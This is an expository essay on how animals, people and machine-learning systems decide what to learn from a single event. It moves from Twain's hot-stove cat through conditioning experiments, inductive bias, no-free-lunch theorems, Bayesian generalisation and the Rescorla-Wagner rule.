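# How animals and machines decide what to learn from a single event

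## One event, many possible lessons

In *Following the Equator* (1897), Mark Twain describes a cat that sits down on a hot stove lid. She never sits on a hot stove lid again, which Twain thinks is good, but she also never sits on a cold one. Twain advises taking from an experience "only the wisdom that is in it".

That is harder than it sounds, because the burn fits many lessons. Here are five:

- Stay off this lid.
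- Stay off all stove lids.
- Stay off lids that are hot.
- Stay out of this kitchen.
- Don't sit down.

Any one of these lessons would have saved the cat from the burn if she had known it beforehand, but each affects her later behavior differently. A cat that has learned to avoid hot lids can still sleep on the stove when the fire is out, while a cat that has learned to avoid the kitchen may miss her dinner. Psychologists and neuroscientists study how animals and people settle on one of the many lessons that fit an event, and computer scientists study the same thing in programs that learn from examples. These fields share some vocabulary, and the cat example can introduce most of the terms.

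### The basic terms

A *cue* is any feature of an event that a learner could come to treat as a signal. The lid's round shape is a cue, and so are its heat, the smell of the kitchen and the cat's act of sitting. The *outcome* is the good or bad consequence that follows the cues, here the burn. A cue's *salience* is how strongly it stands out to a learner. Learners learn faster about more salient cues. A black lid on a black stove is probably less salient to a cat than a sudden smell of singed fur.

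*Punishment* broadly means any unpleasant outcome, but in the strict sense the outcome has to depend on what the learner does. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) contrasts this with Pavlovian fear conditioning, in which a shock follows a light or a tone whatever the animal does. The burn is punishment in the strict sense, since the cat had to sit down to get it. But she also saw the lid just before the pain, so she may simply have become afraid of lids. Either way she stays off the stove, so someone watching her can't tell whether she learned to avoid sitting there or to fear lids.

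The same ambiguity turns up in the laboratory. If a rat presses a lever for food and the experimenter starts delivering a shock after each press, the rat presses less. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues point out that this drop alone does not show whether the rat has learned that pressing brings shocks or is afraid of the lever and the box. They recommend adding a second lever that also delivers food but never leads to a shock. A rat that has learned about its own action gives up the first lever and keeps pressing the second, while a frightened rat presses both less.

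People can also learn that a cue is bad without learning which of their actions brings it. In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025), 267 people played an online game in which clicking on either of two planets could earn points. Clicking on one of the planets also sometimes brought a pirate ship, which took points away. Players generally came to dislike the ship quickly, but only 70 learned from experience to avoid the planet that brought it. Another 126 avoided that planet once the experimenters had explained the connection, and 71 mostly kept clicking on it even then. The players had nine minutes of repeated losses to learn from, while the cat was burned only once.

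Most of the players failed at *credit assignment*, working out which earlier cue or action was responsible for a good or bad outcome. Part of the difficulty is the delay before the outcome. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* gives the example of a cook who hears "great dinner!" and has to guess which of the evening's many steps to repeat. The cat had an easier problem because the pain came the moment she sat. An animal that falls ill hours after a meal has a much harder one, yet many animals learn to avoid the flavour, a reaction known as conditioned taste aversion.

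An event also has several features at once, and even a learner who knows which one matters can learn from the wrong one. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) asked 504 people to choose repeatedly between two colours to win coins. Colour determined the chance of a coin, and the side of the screen on which each colour appeared was random. The experimenters explained this to participants, who had to get a perfect score on a quiz about the rules before starting. Even when the next choice offered two other colours, people were about four percentage points more likely to choose the same side again after a win than after a miss. The effect was small, but it persisted through three days of practice in a second group of 158 people.

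*One-shot learning* is a lasting change in behaviour after a single event or, for a machine, a single training example. The lesson need not be a good one. Twain's cat learned in one shot and got it partly wrong. *Generalisation* is applying what was learned from one case to different cases. Even the narrowest lesson on the list requires some generalisation, because tomorrow the same lid will be in a different light, with a different pan beside it.

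The cat has to generalise from the burn, but the burn alone doesn't determine which generalisation she makes. That depends on her *inductive bias*, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its evidence equally well. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, treat this bias as a feature of all learning, since no set of examples determines the right answer for cases outside it. The bias may come from evolution, earlier experience or the way an engineer built a program. One way to express it is as a *prior*, the probability that a learner gives to each hypothesis before it sees the new evidence. If "lids burn" and "hot things burn" predicted the burn equally well, whichever was more probable to the cat before she sat down is still more probable to her afterwards.

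### Which feature, and how far

The *scope* of a lesson is the range of situations to which the learner applies it. It depends on which feature the learner blames and how far the lesson spreads along that feature. People often combine these two questions when they say the cat learned "too much" from the burn. She could blame the lid, the heat, the room or the act of sitting. If she blames heat, she might avoid only things as hot as the stove, or she might avoid a warm hearthstone as well. If she blames the lid, she might avoid only this one, or she might also avoid other stove lids, saucepan lids or even anything flat and made of iron.

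An experimenter can find out which feature a learner has picked by testing it on items that separate the features. In an example from Dasgupta and colleagues, a learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple circle labelled "fep", and then has to name a green circle. A learner that goes by colour will call it a dax, while one that goes by shape will call it a fep. The two training examples support both answers equally, so the choice shows the learner's bias. People tend to go by shape. The equivalent test for the cat would use a cold lid and a hot griddle. Which feature a learner picks can also depend on the kind of outcome that followed, a pattern called *selective association*. For example, an animal might readily connect a taste with illness but hardly connect the same taste with a shock.

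Dasgupta and colleagues also measure whether a learner decides by a rule that uses as few features as possible or by overall resemblance to the examples it has seen. Standard neural networks leaned towards resemblance. This second bias is related to breadth but distinct from it, because it concerns how many features go into the decision. A cat that attends only to heat still has to decide how broadly to generalize, by drawing a line somewhere between lukewarm and scalding.

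Measuring how broadly a lesson generalizes takes a series of graded tests. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* describes the usual procedure. A person learns, for example, that a circle of one size comes before an electric shock. The experimenter then shows circles of other sizes and records the response to each, which usually weakens as the circles look less like the original. According to *Excessive generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior*, people hurt by one movement can also come to fear movements that look different but serve the same purpose or belong to the same category, such as gardening.

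A learner may mistake a new thing for the old one and respond to it for that reason. *Probing the role of perception in fear generalization* reports that such confusions matter when researchers interpret these graded tests, although fear also spread to stimuli that people had correctly recognised as new. Twain's cat seems to have blamed lids when she should have blamed heat, but she may have blamed heat and been unable to tell which lids were hot, since an iron lid can look much the same hot or cold. In that case, avoiding all lids is reasonable because a burn is worse than a missed nap. Either way, she never sits on a lid again and so gets no further evidence, which is the root of what researchers call the hot stove effect.

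The distinction matters in practice because the two errors need different corrections. A cat that blames lids needs experience with cold lids. A cat that blames heat, and avoids even harmless warmth, needs something like an hour beside a warm radiator, because cold lids would not correct her error.

### How an artificial neural network learns

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by another number, called a *weight*, adds up the results and passes a number on. The network's response to an input depends on its weights. A large language model is a very big neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next.

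A training program gives the network an example and computes the error between its output and the desired one. It then works out, for every weight, which way a slight change would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. For example, a tiny network with three inputs, "lid", "hot" and "kitchen", might output "safe" for the stove when all three are on. The correction would then make all three count more towards "danger", because the single example gives no basis for separating them. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) stresses that the network uses the same weights for everything it does, so a correction for one case can change its behaviour in others. *Fine-tuning* is further training of this kind after a model's main training.

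A language model can also adapt without any change to its weights. If its *context*, the text it is given, includes an account of the burn, the model can use that account to answer a question about stoves. The effect disappears when the account is removed. This is *in-context learning*, a term that *Nested Learning* (2025) traces to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

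A language model can generalise differently from the same information depending on whether it is fine-tuned on it or given it in context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, each starting with the name, then tested whether it could pick the name from the description. The model was almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the sentences, but almost always right when they were in its context. Context may not always give the broader lesson, though. In the same study, fine-tuning did produce some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge. And when Ghosh and colleagues taught 18 models made-up languages, fine-tuning was generally better for recognising new strings from the training language,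 while the two methods did equally well on other languages.

A model can use material in its context at once, but space there is limited and the model has to process the material again each time. A change to the weights takes up no space in the context, but making it takes a lot of computation. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two methods in *agents*, language models that carry out tasks by operating software. In tests of one model with nine billion weights on 109 tasks, putting records of earlier attempts into the context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%. Agents with such records looked things up less often and frequently skipped inspecting the task in front of them.

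Those records are a form of *episodic memory*, which stores particular events rather than rules drawn from them. Someone who remembers "This lid burned me on Tuesday," and not just the rule "Avoid lids," can still decide later which lesson to draw.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorists can work out what a learner with stated assumptions should conclude. They can prove that one burn doesn't show a cat whether lids or heat are the danger, and calculate how strong a prior it would need to decide between them, but they can't determine from theory alone which prior a real cat has.

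That requires a controlled experiment, which changes one cue while holding the others steady. The second lever and the random side of the screen are both ways of doing this. The weakness of such experiments is that a rat in a box meets only the cues that someone has put there.

Brain recordings show when and where activity occurs, for instance whether cells that responded to a flavour become active again during illness. By themselves, they can show only that this activity accompanies learning. To test whether learning depends on it, researchers have to switch the cells on or off and see whether the animal's behaviour changes.

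Field trials try to teach an animal an aversion in its own habitat, among other food and other animals. They are the only direct test of whether an aversion persists outside the laboratory, but they are also the hardest to interpret. If attacks on sheep fall after ranchers put out treated bait, the predators may have learned to avoid sheep, learned to avoid only the bait, or moved elsewhere.

Researchers can control training experiments on neural networks more tightly than any animal study. They can start two identical copies of a network, change a single training example and compare the results. The main worry is that a language model's earlier training will affect the results, so Lampinen and colleagues used invented celebrities and nonsense words, and Ghosh and colleagues used artificial grammars. Such experiments measure the inductive bias of the networks tested. Even if a network and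 a cat both end up avoiding cold lids, they may have learned to do so in quite different ways.

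## What a single example can justify

Suppose the cat notices ten yes-or-no features of any situation, such as whether there is a lid, whether it is hot, whether this is the kitchen, and whether she is sitting. These features combine into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different situations. A complete rule about danger labels each situation "safe" or "dangerous", so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

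The burn establishes that one situation is dangerous, which eliminates the half of the rules that label it safe. The remaining rules split evenly on each of the other 1,023 situations. For example, every remaining rule that labels the same lid dangerous when cold can be paired with a rule that labels the cold lid safe and is otherwise identical. The cat has eliminated an astronomical number of rules but still can't predict anything except a repeat of the same burn.

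More examples don't fix this. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a smaller case, in which someone predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of bowl and 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty. After she has tasted six kinds, four rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other two. Whatever she guesses about those two, she gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules and neither right under the last. The cat could live through 1,023 of her 1,024 situations and still have two rules left, which give opposite labels to the remaining situation.

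This way of counting treats every rule as an equally good candidate, which no real learner does. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that nothing could learn this way. A program that keeps every rule consistent with its examples, and predicts only where all those rules agree, will never predict anything it has not already seen. So it needs an inductive bias, a basis for choosing among rules "other than strict consistency with the instances" (Mitchell, quoted by Gordon and desJardins).

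### Grue and gavagai

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already illustrated the same gap in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to conflicting predictions about the first emerald dug up after *t*.

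Some object that "grue" refers to a date and "green" doesn't, but Goodman argued that this depends on which words you start with. He defined "bleen" as the reverse of grue (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green). For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word that needs a date, since it means grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. Goodman thought people project "green" into the future because they have a long record of doing so, which describes a bias but doesn't prove it right.

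Rules that include a date are occasionally correct. No chemist had made a xenon compound until 23 March 1962, when Neil Bartlett got xenon to react with platinum hexafluoride. Someone who had predicted that xenon would be inert until that day and reactive from then on would have seemed unreasonable, but every test would have matched the prediction.

In an example from W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist is among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past and someone calls out "Gavagai". She will probably write down "rabbit", but *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) lists other things the word might refer to, including brief temporal slices of rabbits and undetached parts of rabbits. All of these are present whenever a rabbit is. According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine accepted that a practical linguist would choose "rabbit" but insisted that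 she has no objective basis for doing so.

These puzzles differ in what it would take to solve them. The cat can find out whether lids or hot things burn by touching one cold lid. Goodman's prospector can wait until *t*, although a new grue with a later date will then fit everything he has seen. Quine held that no evidence would ever be enough. On his view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes it, what a speaker refers to always remains indeterminate. A theory of learning doesn't have to accept a claim that strong. It only has to accept that one burn leaves the cat's question open and that she has to act before she gets more evidence.

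### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert turned the counting argument into a theorem about learning methods. A learning method turns examples into predictions, and the theorem concerns its accuracy on cases that were not among those examples. When this accuracy is averaged over all possible rules, with each rule given the same weight, it is always 50% for yes-or-no questions, whatever the method. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains this by pairing each world in which a method does well with an inverse world, where the labels of the unseen cases are switched and the method does equally badly.

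Researchers often choose between learning programs by *cross-validation*, which means holding back part of the data and using the program that predicts it best. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines a scientist who always picks the program that predicts the held-back data worst. Averaged over all possible rules, this scientist does exactly as well as one who uses cross-validation.

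The theorem weights all rules equally as a mathematical device, and Wolpert denies that this weighting should be read as a belief about the actual world. So the theorem doesn't imply that all learning methods are equally good in practice, or that learning from experience is a matter of luck. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and point out that giving every rule equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. However many cases you have seen, the next one is still a coin toss, so all methods tie. They accept the weaker claim that for every method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it fails and another method succeeds. That is enough to show that a learner needs a bias, but some biases may still suit our world much better than others.

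Wolpert argues that the world's apparent orderliness is not enough reason to dismiss the theorem. Saying that some rules are more likely than others does not tell you which ones, so it can't show that your favourite method is the right one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has given no reason for the equal weighting either. They also think it is a mistake to demand a method that is justified in every possible world. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. Theorists can prove that such a method does about as well as those candidates allow, but the user has to judge from her knowledge of the problem whether the candidates are any good.

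*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence about what sort of order the world has. It measures order by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Each of the cat's rules can be written as a string of 1,024 ones and zeros. A tiny program can produce the string for "dangerous if hot", but almost no other rule has such a short program. By a standard bound cited in the paper, at most one rule in about 6 × 10²⁹ can be shortened by even 100 digits. By contrast, the labels in the real datasets the researchers tested, which included tables of records and pictures, mostly compressed to well below the size that random labels would need.

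Neural networks also seem to be biased towards simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues found that the language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences that a short formula could generate, and that untrained language models with random weights did too. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, although the data had nothing picture-like in it.

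This partly explains why learning works, but it helps the cat less. "Dangerous if hot" and "dangerous if a lid" are about equally short, so a preference for short rules gives no reason to choose between them. The length of a rule also depends on the language it is written in, so Goodman's objection still applies. A sceptic in the tradition of David Hume would add that expecting the next dataset to be compressible because the earlier ones were is itself a generalisation from experience.

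### How much one example should change a learner's mind

If a bias is unavoidable, it makes sense to state it and work out what follows. The psychologist Roger Shepard did this for generalisation in 1987. In his model, an animal finds that one object has an important consequence. It supposes that a whole region of similar objects shares the consequence, but it doesn't know how far the region extends. The probability that a new object also has the consequence is the total probability of all the regions that contain both objects. Fewer regions contain both when the objects are less alike, and Shepard showed that under a wide range of assumptions generalisation falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them.

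In 2001, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended the account to several examples and to hypotheses of any kind, including those unrelated to distance. Under Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the example under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one. Each result is a *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the learner has seen the example.

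Suppose the cat considers three hypotheses about what burns: only this lid, all ten stove lids in the house, or all hundred iron objects in the house, including the lids. She gives them priors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Somebody then randomly picks one of the objects that burn and puts it under her. The probability that it would be this lid is 1 if only this lid burns, 1/10 if all ten lids burn, and 1/100 if all the iron objects burn.

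| What burns | Objects | Prior | Chance of this example | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this lid | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| All stove lids | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| All ironware | 100 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

One example has made the least likely hypothesis the most likely. The *size principle* is that, among hypotheses that include the example, smaller ones gain at the expense of larger ones. Muggleton (2023), in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, traces it to Tenenbaum's 1999 doctoral thesis, where the chance of seeing *m* particular examples under a hypothesis is (1/size)^*m*. The effect therefore grows quickly with more examples. If a second random pick were a different stove lid, the cat could rule out "only this lid", and the probability of "all stove lids" would rise to about 98%. Only ten of the hundred burning objects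 are lids, so two random picks from all hundred would be unlikely to both be lids.

All of this depends on how the example came about. Suppose nobody picked it, and the cat sat on the nearest flat surface. Then she would have sat on this lid whichever hypothesis was true, and all three hypotheses imply that it would burn her. Updating multiplies each prior by the same number, so the posteriors are still 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The burn rules out the possibility that the lid is harmless, but it doesn't make any of the three hypotheses more likely relative to the others.

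In most punishments, an animal goes somewhere or eats something for its own reasons and then suffers the consequence. By contrast, a parent who points at a berry and says "poisonous" has chosen it from among the poisonous ones. A child who hears this warning about three kinds of red berry can therefore reasonably infer that the danger doesn't extend to every kind of berry. A learner that treats a punishment as though it were a warning will draw too narrow a lesson.

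The cat who chose her own seat can still narrow the possibilities, but she needs safe experiences to do so. If she once slept on a cast-iron frying pan unharmed, she can rule out "all ironware". That leaves a probability of 0.25 for this lid alone and 0.75 for all stove lids. Real learners also face possibilities outside this scheme, such as the burn having a new hidden cause. Latent-cause models start from that possibility.

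### When avoidance pays

Whether the cat should avoid an object depends on the harm of a burn and the benefit of a nap, as well as the probability that the object burns. If *p* is that probability, she should avoid the object when *p* times the harm is greater than (1 − *p*) times the benefit. A learner may therefore be right to avoid something it believes is probably safe, if the possible harm is large enough.

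If only the two wider hypotheses include a second stove lid, and somebody picked the first lid from among the burning objects, *p* for the second lid is 0.22 + 0.04, or about 0.26. Avoiding it is worthwhile once the harm is more than about 2.8 times the benefit. The table gives the same calculation for a frying pan, which burns only if all ironware does, and for both objects when the cat found the first lid by herself.

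| | Another stove lid | A frying pan |
|---|---|---|
| Someone picked the first lid from the burning objects | *p* = 0.26; avoid if harm exceeds 2.8 × benefit | *p* = 0.04; avoid if harm exceeds 22 × benefit |
| The cat chose the first lid herself | *p* = 0.90; avoid if harm exceeds 0.11 × benefit | *p* = 0.60; avoid if harm exceeds 0.67 × benefit |

If a burn is exactly as bad as a nap is good, the cat in the top row should sleep wherever she likes except on the original lid, while the cat in the bottom row should keep off all the ironware in the house. Yet both cats have the same priors and the same burn. The priors are invented, and a cat who started with a probability of 0.6 on "only this lid" would end up much bolder. Still, the contrast means an observer can't call an animal's avoidance excessive just because most of the things it avoids turn out to be harmless. The observer would also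 have to know what the animal believed beforehand, how it met the danger and how bad a mistake would be for it.

### The hot stove effect

The sum above treats each decision separately, but a cat who avoids lids also stops learning about them. She will sit again on a lid she wrongly thinks is safe, and the burn will correct her, but she will never find out that a lid she avoids is better than she thinks. The errors that survive are therefore mostly pessimistic. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Twain's cat.

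*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect occurs even if a learner samples something less after a bad start, rather than avoiding it completely. In the main example, payoffs vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the thing twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, or only once more if it is negative. She then averages all the payoffs. Across many such learners, the mean estimate is −0.141, and about 59% end up with a negative estimate.

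A learner whose first two payoffs average +1 and one whose first two average −1 start equally far from the true average of zero. If the lucky learner takes ten more samples, which average zero in expectation, her estimate shrinks to about 2/12, or 0.17. The unlucky learner takes only one more, so she has less evidence to correct her mistake, and her estimate shrinks to about −2/3. Denrell gives the example of a firm that hires fewer graduates from a university after a few disappointing ones. The firm may underrate that university for years even if it weighs its experience without prejudice.

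Denrell proves that the average belief of perfectly rational Bayesian learners is correct, because they give less weight to small samples. But in his simulations, between 53% and 58% of them, depending on how noisy the payoffs were, still finished with a belief below the true average of the alternatives. Fewer learners overestimated that average, but their beliefs were more extreme because they had more evidence.

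The remedy is to count what a trial would teach as part of its benefit. If the stove lid has a *p* of 0.26, as before, and a burn is as bad as five lost naps, the cat should stay off when only a single nap is at stake. A trial has an expected harm of 1.3 lost naps, but there is a 74% chance that it shows her she can sleep there from then on. Assuming that one trial settles the matter, it is worthwhile once she expects at least two chances to sleep there. If a burn is as bad as a hundred lost naps, she would need to expect about 36. If a trial might kill her, almost no number of naps is enough, and she may be wise to keep a belief she can never test.

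### Learning a bias from other tasks

So far the prior has been taken as given, but a learner can form one from problems it has met before. In Goodman's example, you have opened several bags of marbles and found that each held only one colour, though the colour differed from bag to bag. If you then draw one black marble from a new bag, you would probably bet that the rest are black. Goodman called the belief that bags are uniform in colour an *overhypothesis*, because it is a belief about what kind of hypothesis to expect.

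Suppose you think at first that two cases are equally likely. In one, every bag is uniform, either all black or all white, and the two colours are equally common. In the other, every bag is an even mixture of black and white. You draw a marble from a bag, put it back and draw again. The two draws always match if the bags are uniform, and match half the time if they are mixed. After matching pairs from five bags, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of uniform bags. If you then draw one black marble from a sixth bag, the probability that the next marble from it is black is about 98.5%. If you had drawn only one marble from each of the five bags, you would have learned nothing about whether bags are uniform, and opening more bags in the same way would not have helped.

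Statisticians call this approach hierarchical Bayes. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, names it as the earliest approach to learning a bias and then gives a more general treatment. In his model, a learner faces a stream of related tasks, such as recognising one handwritten letter after another. It searches many sets of candidate rules for one that contains a good rule for each task it has practised on. Rotating a letter slightly doesn't change which letter it is, so a set of rules that ignores small rotations will help with every letter, including ones the learner hasn't seen.

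Baxter proves that if the learner practises on enough tasks, with enough examples of each, the set of rules it settles on will probably also contain good rules for new tasks from the same source. When the learner is a neural network looking for useful features, the number of examples needed per task is at most proportional to *a* + *b*/*n*, where *a* is what a task would need if the learner already knew the right features, *b* reflects the number of possible feature sets, and *n* is the number of tasks. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 1,000, a single task would need at most 1,010 units of examples, while a hundred tasks would need at most 20 each. Baxter also describes an experiment in which he and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

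The guarantee applies only to the average over tasks from the same source. If the chosen set of rules has an average error of 1%, up to a tenth of the new tasks could still have an error of 10% or more. Tasks from a different source aren't covered, so a cat that has learned from many kitchens that heat matters and shape doesn't may do badly with snakes. People and some neural networks may have acquired their shape bias by similarly learning which features matter, since shape is usually a good guide to what an object is called.

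*Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2022) describes an artificial problem with an almost total gap between learners that acquire their features from other examples and learners that don't. The learner sorts nine-word sentences into 1,000 categories. The vocabulary has 150 words, which belong to five hidden concepts such as "dairy" and "vegetable", and a sentence's sequence of concepts determines its category. Each category has several training sentences with one common sequence and a single training sentence with a rare one. The test uses new sentences with the rare sequence. If the rare training sentence started "cheese, butter, lettuce", a test sentence might start "butter, yogurt, carrot". The two sentences need not share a word in any position.

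A natural strategy is to find the most similar training sentence and copy its label. This *nearest-neighbour* method needs a formula for measuring similarity, called a *kernel*. Laurent and colleagues prove that with any kernel fixed before knowing which words belong to which concept, nearest neighbour fails on more than 98.4% of the test sentences, averaged over all the ways of assigning words to concepts and choosing the sequences. With five rare examples per category instead of one, the best possible success rate is still under 8%.

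A small neural network trained on the same sentences got 99.8% of them right with one rare example per category. It had learned from the common sentences that "cheese" and "butter" play the same role, so one example was enough. When Laurent and colleagues applied plain nearest neighbour to the network's learned features, the success rate was 99.9%. Copying the most similar example is therefore a good way to learn from one case, if the learner has already learned from other cases what counts as similar.

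The theorem averages over every possible assignment of words to concepts, so, like Wolpert's, it applies to a learner who knows almost nothing about the problem in advance. An engineer who knew that cheese and butter were both dairy could write a formula that never failed. The network's designers also built it to process each word separately and in the same way, which helped because it suits this problem exactly. The network's features would be useless if the words changed meaning.

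### Rules that follow from background knowledge

A person who burns a hand on a stove doesn't usually need a second burn to know that heat was responsible, because she already has a theory about stoves. Computer scientists in the 1980s built programs that learn in a similar way, by *explanation-based learning*. The program starts with general knowledge of its subject. Given one example, it proves that the example had to turn out as it did, then forms a general rule from only the features the proof used. For a cat burned by a round iron stove lid in a kitchen, the proof might be that the fire heated the lid, the lid was iron, hot iron burns skin, and the cat's skin was touching the lid. The proof doesn't use the kitchen or the lid's shape, so the rule leaves them out.

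Such a program deduces its lesson from its theory, so the lesson is as reliable as the theory. The program could have deduced the same lesson without the burn, but the burn identifies which of the countless consequences of its knowledge is worth having ready. A program with a false theory, such as that round things burn, would prove a false lesson from the same burn and treat it as equally certain.

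In 1987, Todd Davies and Stuart Russell described a weaker kind of knowledge, which they called a *determination*. Suppose you know that people of the same nationality generally speak the same language, but you don't know what Brazilians speak. If you meet one Brazilian and she speaks Portuguese, you can conclude that other Brazilians speak it too. You already knew that nationality generally determines language, so you needed only one example to learn which language Brazilians speak.

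This offers a solution to the counting problem described at the start. If the cat knows that heat alone determines whether something burns, only four of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules remain possible, one for each way of labelling hot and cold. A single burn removes two of them. The remaining two both label all 512 hot situations dangerous, so she has learned about 511 situations she has never been in. But they give opposite labels to the 512 cold ones, so even with this knowledge she can't conclude from the burn that a cold lid is safe. To learn that, she needs to have sat on something cold without being burned, as most cats have.

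Muggleton asks when a learner can be confident in a rule from one positive example, given a prior over rules. He uses a puzzle like those in intelligence tests, in which "alice" becomes "ECILA" and the solver must say what "bert" becomes. Most people say "TREB", although a rule that always gives "ECILA" would also fit the example. He assumes that a teacher draws the example at random from the cases to which the true rule applies, as in the size principle, and that the learner balances how short a rule is against how much it covers. The expected error is then at most 4.66 times the share of all possible cases that the true rule covers. If the rule covers 1% of cases, the expected error is below 5%.

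The bound can't by itself show that a learner has generalised. The rule applies so rarely that a learner who memorised the one example and rejected everything else would be wrong on less than 1% of cases. The bound also assumes a teacher who picks examples of the rule, and most animals that get hurt don't have a teacher.

Muggleton's program DeepLog is more convincing. Given only the example of "alice" becoming "ECILA", it produced, in under a second, a short program that reverses and capitalises a word of any length. It built the program from a library of 62 basic operations, including one that capitalises a letter and others that move letters on and off a stack. DeepLog needed only one example because Muggleton had already developed this library while working on 57 different problems.

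## Models of how credit is divided among cues

The cat in the last section compared complete hypotheses about what burns. Psychologists who study conditioning mostly use simpler models, in which an animal has one number for each cue. The number represents how strongly the cue makes the animal expect the outcome, and each event changes the numbers. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known rule for these changes in 1972.

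### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

As Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) set out in *PALMS*, a description of their software for simulating such models, the rule is:

Δ*V*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ × *β* × (*λ* − Σ*V*)

- *V*ᵢ is the *associative strength* of cue *i*, the number just described, and Δ*V*ᵢ is the change in it after one event.
- *α*ᵢ is the cue's salience and *β* is the salience of the outcome. Both depend on physical intensity and stay constant.
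- *λ* is the largest total strength that the outcome can support. It is zero if the outcome doesn't occur.
- Σ*V* is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present.

The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between what happened and what the cues together predicted. Earlier rules subtracted only the cue's own strength, so each cue gained strength as if no other cue were present.

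Suppose an animal tastes something new under a new light and then falls ill. The taste has a salience of 0.4, the light has a salience of 0.1, and *β* and *λ* are both 1. Neither cue predicts anything yet, so the prediction error is 1, and the taste gains 0.4 and the light 0.1. If the same thing happens again, the cues already predict 0.5 together, so the error is 0.5, and the taste gains 0.2 and the light 0.05.

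| Number of events | Taste (with the light) | Light (with the taste) | Light on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Many | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

In the long run, the light gains only one-fifth of the strength it would have gained without the taste. Psychologists call this *overshadowing*, and Ivan Pavlov described it in 1927. But after one event, the light has a strength of 0.10 with or without the taste. New cues have no strength, so Σ*V* is zero and each cue gains as much as it would have gained alone. The rule therefore predicts no overshadowing from a single event if all the cues are new.

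### Overshadowing after one event

Rats show overshadowing after one event. Kwok, Harris and Boakes (2016), in *Timing of interfering events in one-trial serial overshadowing of a taste aversion*, gave rats sugar water and, 65 minutes later, an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. During the wait, some rats drank a weak acid and others drank plain water. Three days later, the rats that had drunk acid drank more sugar water than the others, so the acid had weakened their aversion to sugar.

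The acid had more effect when the rats drank it 50 minutes after the sugar, shortly before the injection, than when they drank it 10 minutes after. Each group had only eight rats, but a second experiment supported the result. In that experiment, the gap between sugar and acid stayed at 50 minutes, but the injection came half an hour later. The aversion to sugar was stronger, even though the sugar was further from the illness. In both experiments, the rats that most avoided the acid avoided the sugar least, as if the two cues shared a fixed amount of blame.

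Rats could attribute some of the injection's effects even to a change of cage. Those that spent a few minutes in an unfamiliar cage immediately before the injection developed a weaker aversion to sugar. The cage had no reliable effect if the rats left it ten minutes before the injection or had visited it on earlier days.

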